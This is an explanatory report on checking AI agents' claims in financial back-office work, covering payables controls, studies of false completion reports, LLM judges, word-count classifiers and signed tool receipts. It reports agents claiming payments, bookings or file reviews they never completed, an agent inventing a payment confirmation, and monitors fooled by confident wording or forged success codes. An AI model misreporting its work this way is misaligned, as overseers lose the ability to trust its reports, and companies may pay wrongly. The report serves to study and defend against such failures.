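# Independent verification of AI agents' claims in financial back-office work

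## How a supplier payment is made, recorded and reported

In accounts payable, a company's staff receive suppliers' invoices, check them, enter them in the books and pay them. Companies have begun to give some of this work, and related jobs such as the month-end close, to AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model (LLM) that can operate other software. An agent usually finishes a job with a short message about what it did, and sometimes the message is wrong. A false completion report, also called "false success" in some papers, is an agent's statement that a task is done when the relevant records show it is not.

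Clerks have always been able to say that a bill was paid when it wasn't, and accountants long ago developed checks that don't depend on the clerk's word. Those checks are the obvious protection against a false report from an AI agent, though accountants designed them for human clerks.

### From order to bank statement

Suppose a company orders 400 pumps at $120 each. Its buyer enters purchase order 4107 in the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds its orders, receipts, invoices, payments and ledger. Only 380 pumps arrive. Warehouse staff count them and enter a goods receipt for 380. The supplier then sends invoice 7781 for all 400, or $48,000. The company owes only for the pumps it received, so the correct payment is $45,600.

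The ledger works by double entry: every transaction goes into at least two accounts, and total debits must equal total credits. A debit increases an asset such as stock, or reduces a debt. A credit does the reverse. Companies handle short deliveries in different ways. Suppose this one posts the invoice in full (posting means entering it in the ledger), holds back payment, and obtains a credit note from the supplier for the missing twenty pumps. Leaving out the interim entries that many ERP systems make when goods arrive, the books look like this:

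| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Company posts invoice 7781 | Stock $48,000 | Accounts payable $48,000 |
| Company posts the credit note | Accounts payable $2,400 | Stock $2,400 |
| Company pays the supplier | Accounts payable $45,600 | Bank $45,600 |

At the end, the company owes nothing on the invoice, and its stock is valued at $45,600, the cost of 380 pumps. The table shows "Accounts payable" as one running total. The payables ledger breaks that total down, listing each supplier's invoices, credits and payments separately, so a clerk can look up invoice 7781 and see whether it is still open.

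Double entry catches entries whose debits and credits don't match, but little else. If nobody asks for the credit note and the company pays $48,000, the invoice closes, debits still equal credits, and nothing in these accounts looks odd. But the company has overpaid by $2,400 and carries 380 pumps at the price of 400. Someone would have to check the goods receipt or count the pumps to find the error.

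To make the payment, the ERP system selects approved invoices that are due and writes a payment file, a list of instructions for the bank giving each payee's name, account number, amount and reference. It takes the account numbers from its supplier records. The company sends the file to the bank, which acknowledges it. Settlement happens later, when the money has moved between banks. Many ERP systems mark an invoice as paid when they produce the file, so the ledger can show a payment some hours or days before it settles. The bank statement, with its line for $45,600 going out, is the first record from outside the company that the money has left.

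### The six facts in "Invoice 7781 has been paid"

Suppose an agent handles the invoice and reports, "Invoice 7781 has been paid." A manager will normally take this to mean six things, and the evidence for them is in different places.

| Fact | What it means for invoice 7781 | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Someone with authority agreed to pay $45,600 | Approval history in the ERP system |
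| Posted | The invoice, credit note and payment are in the ledger | Payables ledger |
| Sent | The bank received an instruction to pay | The bank's acknowledgement |
| Settled | The money moved and did not come back | Bank statement, including later days |
| Right payee | The account belongs to the supplier on order 4107 | Bank details that someone confirmed with the supplier |
| Right amount | The payment was $45,600 and not $48,000 | Order, goods receipt and invoice together |

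Most of these facts can be false while others are true. A payment can settle without anyone having approved it, and an approved invoice can stay in the ledger for weeks with no instruction to the bank. The payee is harder to verify because a bank statement may confirm which account received the money, but checking that the account belongs to the pump supplier requires evidence from outside the records. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the documentation for an invoice agent in the company's Business Central ERP product, notes that companies usually check this by telephoning the supplier's finance department before they approve a new vendor.

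### How an agent acts, and where its closing message comes from

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) defines agentic AI as a system that can interpret a goal, break it into steps, look up relevant knowledge, call tools, monitor how the steps turn out, and return or carry out a result within set limits. A tool here is a function that ordinary software makes available to the model, such as one that looks up an invoice or creates a payment.

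An LLM only produces text, so it cannot change the ledger directly. It acts by writing a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example to create a payment of $45,600 for invoice 7781. The software that runs the agent recognises the request, calls the ERP system, and adds the result (a payment number or an error) to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or other text. This cycle, known as ReAct, repeats until the task is complete. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes it as the default design for LLM agents. Some agents work through screens instead. The Microsoft agent moves between pages, selects actions and types in data as a human user would.

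In the usual design, the cycle ends when the model writes a reply with no tool request, and that reply is the closing message. The model generates it like any other text, as a likely continuation of the text so far. If that text contains a successful payment, a true message is more likely but not guaranteed. A payment entry in the ERP system, by contrast, exists because the system's own code ran the transaction.

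Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, while the database has no record of it. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, tended not to catch such errors. It explained in its written reasoning why the action should have worked, without checking the database, and then reported success.

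How much of a payment an agent may carry out alone varies a good deal in late 2026. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, describes a pilot at the permissive end. An agent from BILL, a payments software company, starts and completes invoice payments with no human authenticating them, using a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only invoices the buyer has already approved. The billing company Billtrust also verifies the agent before letting it into a supplier's payment website, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026).

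Other products let a single system handle more of the payment process. Payouts.com sells a suite of agents that process invoices, set up vendors, execute payouts and reconcile transactions, and that refer decisions outside preset limits to a person (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*). *Visa and Lianlian Take Agentic AI Into B2B Payments*, from finews.asia, describes a transaction in which one agent compared suppliers, placed the order and paid, also within preset limits. Microsoft puts tighter limits on its agent, which drafts purchase invoices that a supervisor can review. Any vendor the agent creates stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft's documentation lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported, so the agent itself would not compare invoice 7781 with order 4107.

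Koch and Wellbrock list autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable places for a smaller company to start. Small and mid-size businesses may be similarly cautious. In a survey of 2,474 of them that PYMNTS reports, 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills, and 21% wanted it to pay them.

### Five kinds of false completion report

The claim "Invoice 7781 has been paid" can be false in at least five ways. These failures leave different traces, so a check that finds one can miss another. Three of the examples below come from *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade the work of computer-using agents. Its cases are office and programming tasks, but the same failures can occur in a payment run.

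1. No call was made. The agent reads the invoice, perhaps looks up the supplier, and writes that it has paid. The ERP system holds no payment because nobody asked it for one. In an *OSReward* case the task required the agent to run a particular command, the command never appeared on the screen, and the agent's own narration made the run look finished.

2. The call was rejected. The agent asks for the payment, the ERP system returns an error (the vendor is blocked, say), and the closing message reports success anyway.

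3. Only part was done. The agent posts the invoice but never creates the payment, or pays 28 invoices out of a batch of 30 and reports the batch as complete. A late success can bury earlier failures: in another *OSReward* case an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a drawing, then saved the file without trouble, and the clean save hid the errors.

4. The agent used the wrong record, payee or amount. It pays $48,000, or pays invoice 7718, or sends the money to an account the supplier closed last year. Every call succeeds. *OSReward* has a spreadsheet version, with a plausible formula and a completed save, where the result was zero although the source figures visibly were not.

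5. The payment was accepted but never settled, or was returned. The bank takes the instruction and the ERP system marks the invoice as paid. Then the payment fails at a later stage, or the receiving bank sends the money back.

If the agent never made the call, or the ERP system rejected it, checking the ERP system will usually reveal the problem because the payment is missing. A wrong amount is harder to detect. If the agent pays $48,000 in error, the ERP system and the bank both record $48,000, which matches the agent's claim. If a payment is returned, the ERP system still matches the agent's claim, and only the bank's records show the return. In that case, the agent's claim may have been reasonable given the evidence it had at the time, even though the claim became false, or proved to be false, a day later.

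A rejected call can also lead to a wrong payment. The Microsoft agent can try to clear a validation error by reading the message on the screen and changing what it typed. This is usually desirable, but the new entry can pass validation and still be wrong. For example, if the agent picks a different supplier with a similar name, the call succeeds with the wrong payee.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas use "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state by breaking the rules along the way, a problem Advani keeps separate from false success. For example, an agent might send $45,600 to the right account without the required approval. Advani defines a false success as a claim that the system's final state contradicts, so this payment isn't one if the test checks only the money. In accounting it is still a failure, because "paid" implied "approved".

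None of these descriptions covers motive. Advani says that false success can be viewed as a kind of hallucination (confident false output from an LLM) triggered by the agent's own tool results. An agent might also misreport deliberately, for instance to hide a mistake. A check on the outcome works in either case, because it only tests whether the supplier's bank has the $45,600. But motive affects which records the check can rely on. An agent that made an error leaves the records as they are, while a deceptive agent may change any record it can. A check that should work in both cases therefore has to use records the agent cannot change.

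### Independent evidence and the classic controls

Independent evidence is a record that the agent making the claim could not write, alter or select. The agent's closing message doesn't qualify because the agent wrote it, nor does a "paid" flag in the ERP system if the agent's login can edit it. Selection is easier to overlook, because even when a bank statement is reliable, an agent that chooses which page to show can pick out a $45,600 payment for a different invoice. The statement is independent evidence if the bank sends it directly to the checker.

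A record's independence therefore depends more on the agent's permissions than on the type of record. A database entry can be no better as evidence than a chat message if the agent can write it. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks that Advani used, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the outcome.

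Accountants classify controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an error or fraud before it takes effect, as when an ERP system blocks a payment that nobody has approved. A detective control finds the problem afterwards. McGraw Hill's auditing glossary gives the example of a bank reconciliation by someone independent of the people who handle cash. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Congress's audit office writes for federal managers, emphasises preventive controls. This makes sense for improper payments, since money is hard to recover once it has gone. Preventive controls help less when an agent reports a payment it never made, because there is no transaction to stop. A detective control is needed to find that the supplier is still unpaid.

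Three controls do most of this work in accounts payable.

A three-way match compares the purchase order, the goods receipt and the supplier's invoice before anyone approves the invoice for payment. For invoice 7781, it would show that the supplier billed for twenty pumps it did not deliver.

A reconciliation compares two records of the same events, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and requires an explanation for every difference. It would expose a payment that appears in the ERP system but never appears on the bank statement.

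Segregation of duties divides authorising, executing, recording and checking among different parties so that none of them can both cause an error and hide it. A common form in payments is maker-checker, in which one party enters a transaction and another must approve it before it takes effect.

The match and the reconciliation both depend on segregation of duties, because comparing two records proves little if the same party produced both. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that an agent's authority is a bigger risk than its hallucinations, because letting an AI create vendors, approve invoices and release payments gives one identity powers that companies spent decades keeping apart. If the agent that handles invoice 7781 can also edit the goods receipt, it can change the quantity received from 380 to 400, and the three-way match will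 pass at $48,000.

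## How often agents report success falsely, and whether a second model notices

The cheapest check on an agent's closing message is to have a second model read it along with the transcript of the run, which contains the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. A company that relies on this check needs to know how often agents report falsely and how many of those reports the second model catches. Advani measured both in customer service and personal apps. Later studies looked at coding, document review and web tasks. None of these studies tested an agent that pays invoices, so their rates give a rough sense of the problem's size but can't predict the rates in accounts payable.

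### False reports as a share of failures

Most of Advani's data come from tau2-bench, a simulation in which an agent changes flights, handles returns or fixes phone problems while another LLM plays the customer. When a run ends, ordinary code compares the database with the state the task required. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed.

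Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two lists of phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot", "unable to process" and handing the customer to a human counted as admissions of failure. A failure was labelled a false success if its message contained only claims of success, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. A person labelled 200 of the runs by hand and agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of them.

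This method counts an agent that refunds the wrong order the same as one that refunds nothing, if both report a refund. A payables manager would probably want both counted, since both reports are misleading, but the totals can't show how many agents skipped the action and how many did it incorrectly.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False reports as a share of failed runs | As a share of all runs |
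|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The larger percentages are shares of failed runs. Nearly half of the failed airline runs ended in a false report, but most airline runs succeeded, so only about one in ten of all airline runs ended that way.

The second dataset comes from AppWorld, which simulates tasks in email, shopping and payment apps. Advani excluded the two agent designs that always wrote "success" and the runs that ended without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This count doesn't use a phrase list, so it doesn't depend on how an agent words its message. However, the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) were older and weaker.

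A manager who receives a success report wants a different number, the share of such reports that are false. Advani's counts allow a rough estimate. The two remaining AppWorld designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false. On tau2-bench the share was about 7%, assuming that every successful run ended with a claim of success. Much of the difference arises because the agents failed at their tasks more often on AppWorld.

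Models also differ widely in how often they report success after failing. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, with the two Claude models at around 30–35%. On AppWorld, the range was 67% to 89%. The share of AppWorld failures reported as successes was lower on the hardest tasks (70.1%) than on the easiest (88.2%). It was lowest, at 65.2%, for tasks in the Amazon app, and Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete step such as placing an order. Paying an invoice also requires such a step, which is mildly encouraging.

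### Why telecom was different

Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks ended in a false report. Advani suggests this may be because the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state independently. If so, the result supports the accounting practice of giving a second party its own view of the records.

Telecom had 15 false reports in 442 failures, against roughly 177 in 393 for airlines, and a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The phrase lists may account for some of it. They include "refunded", "cancelled" and "your reservation is confirmed", which suit airlines and shops. A false "your mobile data is working again" matches neither list and would count as ambiguous. But only 18% of telecom failures had ambiguous messages. Even if all of those were false reports, the telecom share would be about 21%, less than half the airline figure.

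The gap is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Only one domain lets the customer check the system's state, and its tasks differ in other ways too, since the agent troubleshoots a device rather than changing an order. Advani hypothesizes that the customer's independent check explains the gap. Testing this would require running the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the system's state and once with a customer who can't.

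### An unconfirmed flight becomes a calendar entry

A false report does more damage when the agent then acts on it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The agent had to book flights on a travel website, pay for them and add them to the user's calendar.

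The agent reached the payment page and clicked the Pay button. The browser tool's response included a reminder to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a payment confirmation message. The tool's output contained no such message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form with its Pay button. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two real Google Calendar events with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

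The entry in that calendar and the agent's report came from the same unsupported belief, but anyone who opened the calendar would see what looked like independent confirmation. An accounts payable agent could create the same problem by writing "paid" in a supplier's file after a payment it never confirmed, and a colleague might later rely on that note to answer the supplier's complaint.

Researchers had already seen agents assume that an earlier step had succeeded. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried to switch from one colleague's chat to another's. The switch failed and the screen still showed the first chat, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and sent one man's password to the other.

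### Rates in late 2026

The models in Advani's study date from 2024 to early 2026. Newer models complete much more work, and some are better at admitting failure, but false reports remain common on long, tedious jobs.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit. The researchers checked the record of tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, under which one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as read.

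Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs, and didn't mention the unopened files in another 27.5% of the incomplete runs. Claude Fable 5 made explicit false claims in 39 of 100 runs and GPT-5.6-sol in 34. Grok-4.6 made them in only 8, but didn't mention the unopened files in another 54.

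Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of files read, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

These rates come from tasks that the researchers deliberately made demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Paying one approved invoice is much easier than those tasks. Checking every open invoice before a month-end close is more like them, because it is long and repetitive and the agent's final message doesn't show whether it skipped a few.

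Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between software developers and their agents. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning any claim about the work that the agent's own records contradict or don't support. This definition is broader than false reports of completion. In a separate collection of 339 claims, most of which agents had retracted when challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved and only 4% misstated which actions had taken place. In one of these cases, an agent announced that its fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a genuine health check of the previous version of the software. The equivalent in accounts payable would be confirming this month's payment with last month's bank acknowledgement.

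A small set of robot tasks gives better evidence about the newest models. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot and report at the end whether they succeeded, and a separate program checks the outcome. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of 75 attempts. It reported 14 of those failures, claimed success in three and made no clear statement in the other three. Of the other two models, one reported only 14 of its 38 failures and the other only 12 of its 41.

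Models still overstate their results on harder work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to have recent models invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best effort achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

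AI developers now look for false reports of success in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety reports, released with its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's November guide to a newer model, has sections on final reports and on agents that stop before the work is done.

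One possible cause of false reports is training that rewards work for looking finished. OpenAI blamed such training for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs where they had not completed one. It is unclear whether such rewards caused those claims, and the researchers did not try to find out.

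### What a second model sees in the transcript

Advani used five LLMs as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each read about 300 tau2-bench runs, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. Advani turned the answers into suspicion scores and evaluated them with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false report a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

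Advani tried showing the judges the full transcript, removing everything the agent wrote, having them work through a checklist and having them go turn by turn. The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. The same model scored 0.576 with the message included. Three of the judges also saw the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, but even the best of them scored 0.632.

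The likely reason is that the judges treated confident wording as evidence of success. Advani compared their scores for runs in which the agent failed but claimed success with their scores for runs in which it failed and said so. A good judge would have rated both groups as equally suspicious, but all five judges, under every prompt, rated the admitted failures as more suspicious. In a smaller test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident claims of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. This changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, in 11 of 45 runs each.

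Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The test set contained 100 false reports and 100 honest failures, and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was always "no", and a judge that gave it with equal confidence every time would score exactly 0.5.

Newer judges do much better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agent's report and the transcript up to that point, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers then built FaithDetector, which has the same model split the report into separate claims, compare each with the records and quote the evidence. It caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one case, FaithDetector caught an error that the simpler prompt had missed,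 where an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll" but the code loaded more items through a button.

The comparison with Advani's judges is loose, because the tasks differ and judging one claim is easier than judging a whole run. But GPT-6 Astra missed two claims in five when given a plain question, so a newer model alone doesn't solve the problem. More specific questions seem to help. Baek and colleagues wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task and found that their judge could generally identify false claims of success. When an agent told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached, the judge flagged that the call to the email tool contained no attachment. This approach should suit accounts payable, where the same few tasks recur, so a company could write the questions once. For invoice 7781, one question might be "Did the agent call the payment tool with the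 amount $45,600?"

Smyth and colleagues left even less to the judge. They used ordinary code to work out which files the agent had opened, then gave the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only that list and the agent's finished work. The judge had only to decide whether the report admitted the gaps in what the agent had read.

A transcript can mislead even a good judge, because the records in it can be wrong. Yang and colleagues scored only claims that the agent's records could settle. In one test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site. The researchers had arranged for it to receive a forged reply with the web's standard success code, and it declared the job finished without checking the order's status. A second model reading that transcript would find a request, a success code and a report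 that matched them. If it runs on the same underlying model as the agent, it may also be inclined to assume that the code meant the return had gone through.

### Counting words instead

Advani got better results from a much simpler program. It counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in a run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and feeds the counts to a set of decision trees trained on runs whose outcome is known. "Has been", "successfully" and "refund of" were among the most useful terms. On tasks that did not appear in its training data, the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, against about four seconds for an LLM judge. The classifier learned which wording tends to accompany false reports in this particular kind of work, but it does not check whether a refund exists. An LLM judge given no examples of past outcomes cannot learn those patterns.

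Advani proposes using it for triage, with people reviewing the most suspicious runs. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were correct. The best LLM judge, also flagging 10%, caught 13% of the false reports, and 58% of its flags were correct.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because false reports made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. With that many false reports, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about a fifth of the false reports. A fairer comparison is the share of true reports flagged by mistake, which was about 5% for the classifier and 8% for the judge. The classifier caught far more false reports and raised fewer false alarms. A larger share of the judge's flags were correct because its sample contained more false reports. On the classifier's mix of runs,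 only about 11% of the judge's flags would have been correct.

Part of the classifier's lead may come from recognising telecom conversations rather than false reporting. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs but only 2% of the false reports, so a program that flagged every conversation outside telecom would score about 0.71 on that mix. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge.

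With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a simpler version of the classifier recovered to 0.79–0.83. To match this, a company would need at least 50 confirmed false reports from its own invoice agent, which it could get only by first checking the agent's reports against other records for some time.

### When false reports are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common false reports are. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 completion reports and 700 are false, close to the 7% in Advani's test. The classifier flags 1,000 reports, including 504 (72%) of the false ones. The other 496 flagged reports are true. About half the flags are therefore correct, which makes them worth a reviewer's time.

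If the agent were better or the work easier, perhaps only 50 of the 10,000 reports would be false. With the same error rates, the classifier would catch 72% of the false reports, or 36. It would also flag about 531 of the 9,950 true reports, the same 5.3% rate as before (496 of 9,300). A reviewer would have 567 flagged reports to check, of which 36 would be false. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would fall from 50% to about 6%.

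In general, if *b* is the share of reports that are false, *r* the share of false reports that the checker flags, and *f* the share of true reports that it flags by mistake, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, true reports so outnumber false ones that most flags fall on true reports, even if *f* is low. The same is true of the newer judges. The table uses the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra on single claims about coding work, so the comparison is only illustrative.

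| Checker | Flags if 700 of 10,000 are false | Correct flags | Flags if 50 of 10,000 are false | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani's classifier | 1,000 | 504 (50%) | 567 | 36 (6%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, plain question | 806 | 418 (52%) | 445 | 30 (7%) |
| FaithDetector | 817 | 609 (75%) | 266 | 43 (16%) |

FaithDetector does best in both cases, but at the lower rate five of every six flags would still be false alarms. A stricter threshold has limited benefit. When set to flag 5% of runs in Advani's test, the classifier caught 51% of false reports. At a rate of 50 false reports in 10,000, about 14% of its flags would be correct, and it would miss about half of the false reports.

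With the classifier at its original setting, a reviewer would open about sixteen flagged payments to find one that was falsely reported. After a few weeks, many people would start approving flagged payments without looking closely. The reviewer would never see the other 14 false reports. The reviewer also needs evidence other than the transcript, because rereading it would repeat the classifier's problem. The obvious source is the ERP system, and if a state check there is practical for the flagged reports, a company could run it on all 10,000.

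## Signed records of what the agent's tools did

A transcript is weak evidence partly because the model writes much of it. The software that runs the agent, called the runtime, can keep better records because it makes the tool calls and receives the replies itself. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the runtime signs a record of every call, known as a tool receipt, and checks the agent's claims against these receipts.

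The zero-knowledge proofs in Basu's title can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but they take minutes per query. They also don't show that the output is true, since a model can run exactly as designed and still claim to have made a payment that it never made.

### A receipt for invoice 7781

Receipts rely on two standard tools. One is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Basu uses the hash function SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A stored hash of the ERP system's reply therefore lets someone check later whether a copy is genuine.

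An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) is calculated from the data and a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce the right code. If the code matches, a key holder made the record and nobody has changed it since. A hash alone doesn't stop forgery, because anyone who edits the data can compute a new hash.

For a payment on invoice 7781, the process would go like this:

1. The model requests a call to the payment tool, giving the invoice, supplier and amount.
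2. The runtime calls the ERP system and receives its reply.
3. The runtime hashes the inputs and the reply, copies out important facts such as the amount, signs the receipt and stores it.
4. The model receives the reply and the receipt's ID, but never the key or the full receipt.
5. The model writes its message. It also tags each claim with a source, such as "tool output" or "inference", and cites a receipt.
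6. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. The user sees the message with a trust level from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

The receipt might contain the following, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| ID | r-20931 |
| Tool | create_payment |
| Input hash | 8c41…e7, from "invoice 7781, supplier 2206, $45,600" |
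| Output hash | f09b…3a, from the ERP system's full reply |
| Result count | 1 |
| Facts | Payment 90317, amount $45,600, status "created" |
| Time and duration | 14:02:11, 210 milliseconds |
| Signature | 51d2…c8 |

The signature in Basu's formula covers the ID, tool name, both hashes and time. It leaves out the result count and the facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Under this formula, someone who could edit stored receipts could change $45,600 to $48,000 in the facts without invalidating the signature. If the company kept the original reply, it could still detect the change, because the signature covers that reply's hash, but signing every field would be simpler.

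If the agent never requested the payment, it has no receipt to cite. If the ERP system rejected the request, the receipt contains the error. The runtime makes exactly one receipt per call, so an agent that made 28 payments cannot support a claim that it made 30. The full set of receipts also shows calls that the agent left out of its message, such as a second payment on the same invoice.

An agent makes a subtler error if it reads the status "created" in the table and writes "Invoice 7781 has been paid", presenting an inference as a fact. Basu's checker is also meant to catch this error, but it is less successful.

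### How well the comparison works

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, each with a user's request, simulated tool results and an agent's reply. Basu planted an error in 1,200 of them, 200 for each of six types of error, and left the other 600 without errors.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
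| A wrong fact, such as a price or a name | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The check added about 12 milliseconds per reply and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. The best alternative, a small classifier trained on features of the replies, caught 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives NabaOS's overall detection rate as 91%, but the six rates above average 87%. Since each type has the same number of scenarios, the two figures should agree.

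If 50 of 10,000 completion reports were false, as in the earlier example, then at Basu's overall rates NabaOS would catch about 45 of them and also flag 398 true ones. NabaOS missed almost 6% of the invented calls, even though looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should fail every time, so some of these mistakes probably come from interpreting prose. An accounts payable agent could instead fill in a form with the payment number, amount and status, which code could compare exactly with the receipts.

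Planted errors are also more clear-cut than real ones. To simulate an invented call, Basu inserted the ID of a call that didn't exist, but a real agent might just write that it has refunded $686 and cite nothing. The checker relies partly on the model to tag its own claims. Claude models did so in about 92% of replies, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. NabaOS treats an untagged reply as ungrounded, which is cautious but could send hundreds of true reports in every 10,000 to a human reviewer. A dishonest model could also label its inferences as tool output. The checks for missing calls and wrong counts would still work, because they compare the reply with the receipts regardless of the tags.

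### What a valid receipt leaves open

If the agent pays $48,000 and says so, the checker marks the claim as fully verified, because the receipt doesn't mention the 380 pumps in the warehouse. The checker also marks the claim as fully verified if the agent enters an account number from a fraudulent email, because the runtime signs whatever the agent entered and whatever the tool returned.

The tool can also be wrong. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the "fully verified" claims were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the simulated tool had returned bad data. In the shopping-site test where researchers sent an agent a forged success code, a runtime would have signed the forged code. For payments, the receipt also can't show settlement, because the runtime signs it within moments of the ERP system's reply, when the bank may not yet have the instruction.

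How far a receipt can be trusted also depends on who holds the key. With an HMAC, the same key signs and verifies, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Safe* that a company therefore can't safely give the key to an outside verifier, and that a shared key can't show which of several agents signed. Public-key signatures solve both problems. Each signer keeps its own private key, and anyone can verify its signatures with the matching public key, which can't create new ones. An auditor would need receipts signed this way. The company would also have to keep the private key off any machine where the agent can run commands.

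Signed records are harder to produce for agents that work through screens. Basu doesn't produce receipts for agents whose internal tool calls the runtime can't control, and relies on other checks, such as reopening cited web pages and repeating calculations. If a runtime does control the clicks, it can sign a record that the agent pressed "Post" at 14:02, but the record doesn't show what the ERP system did next.

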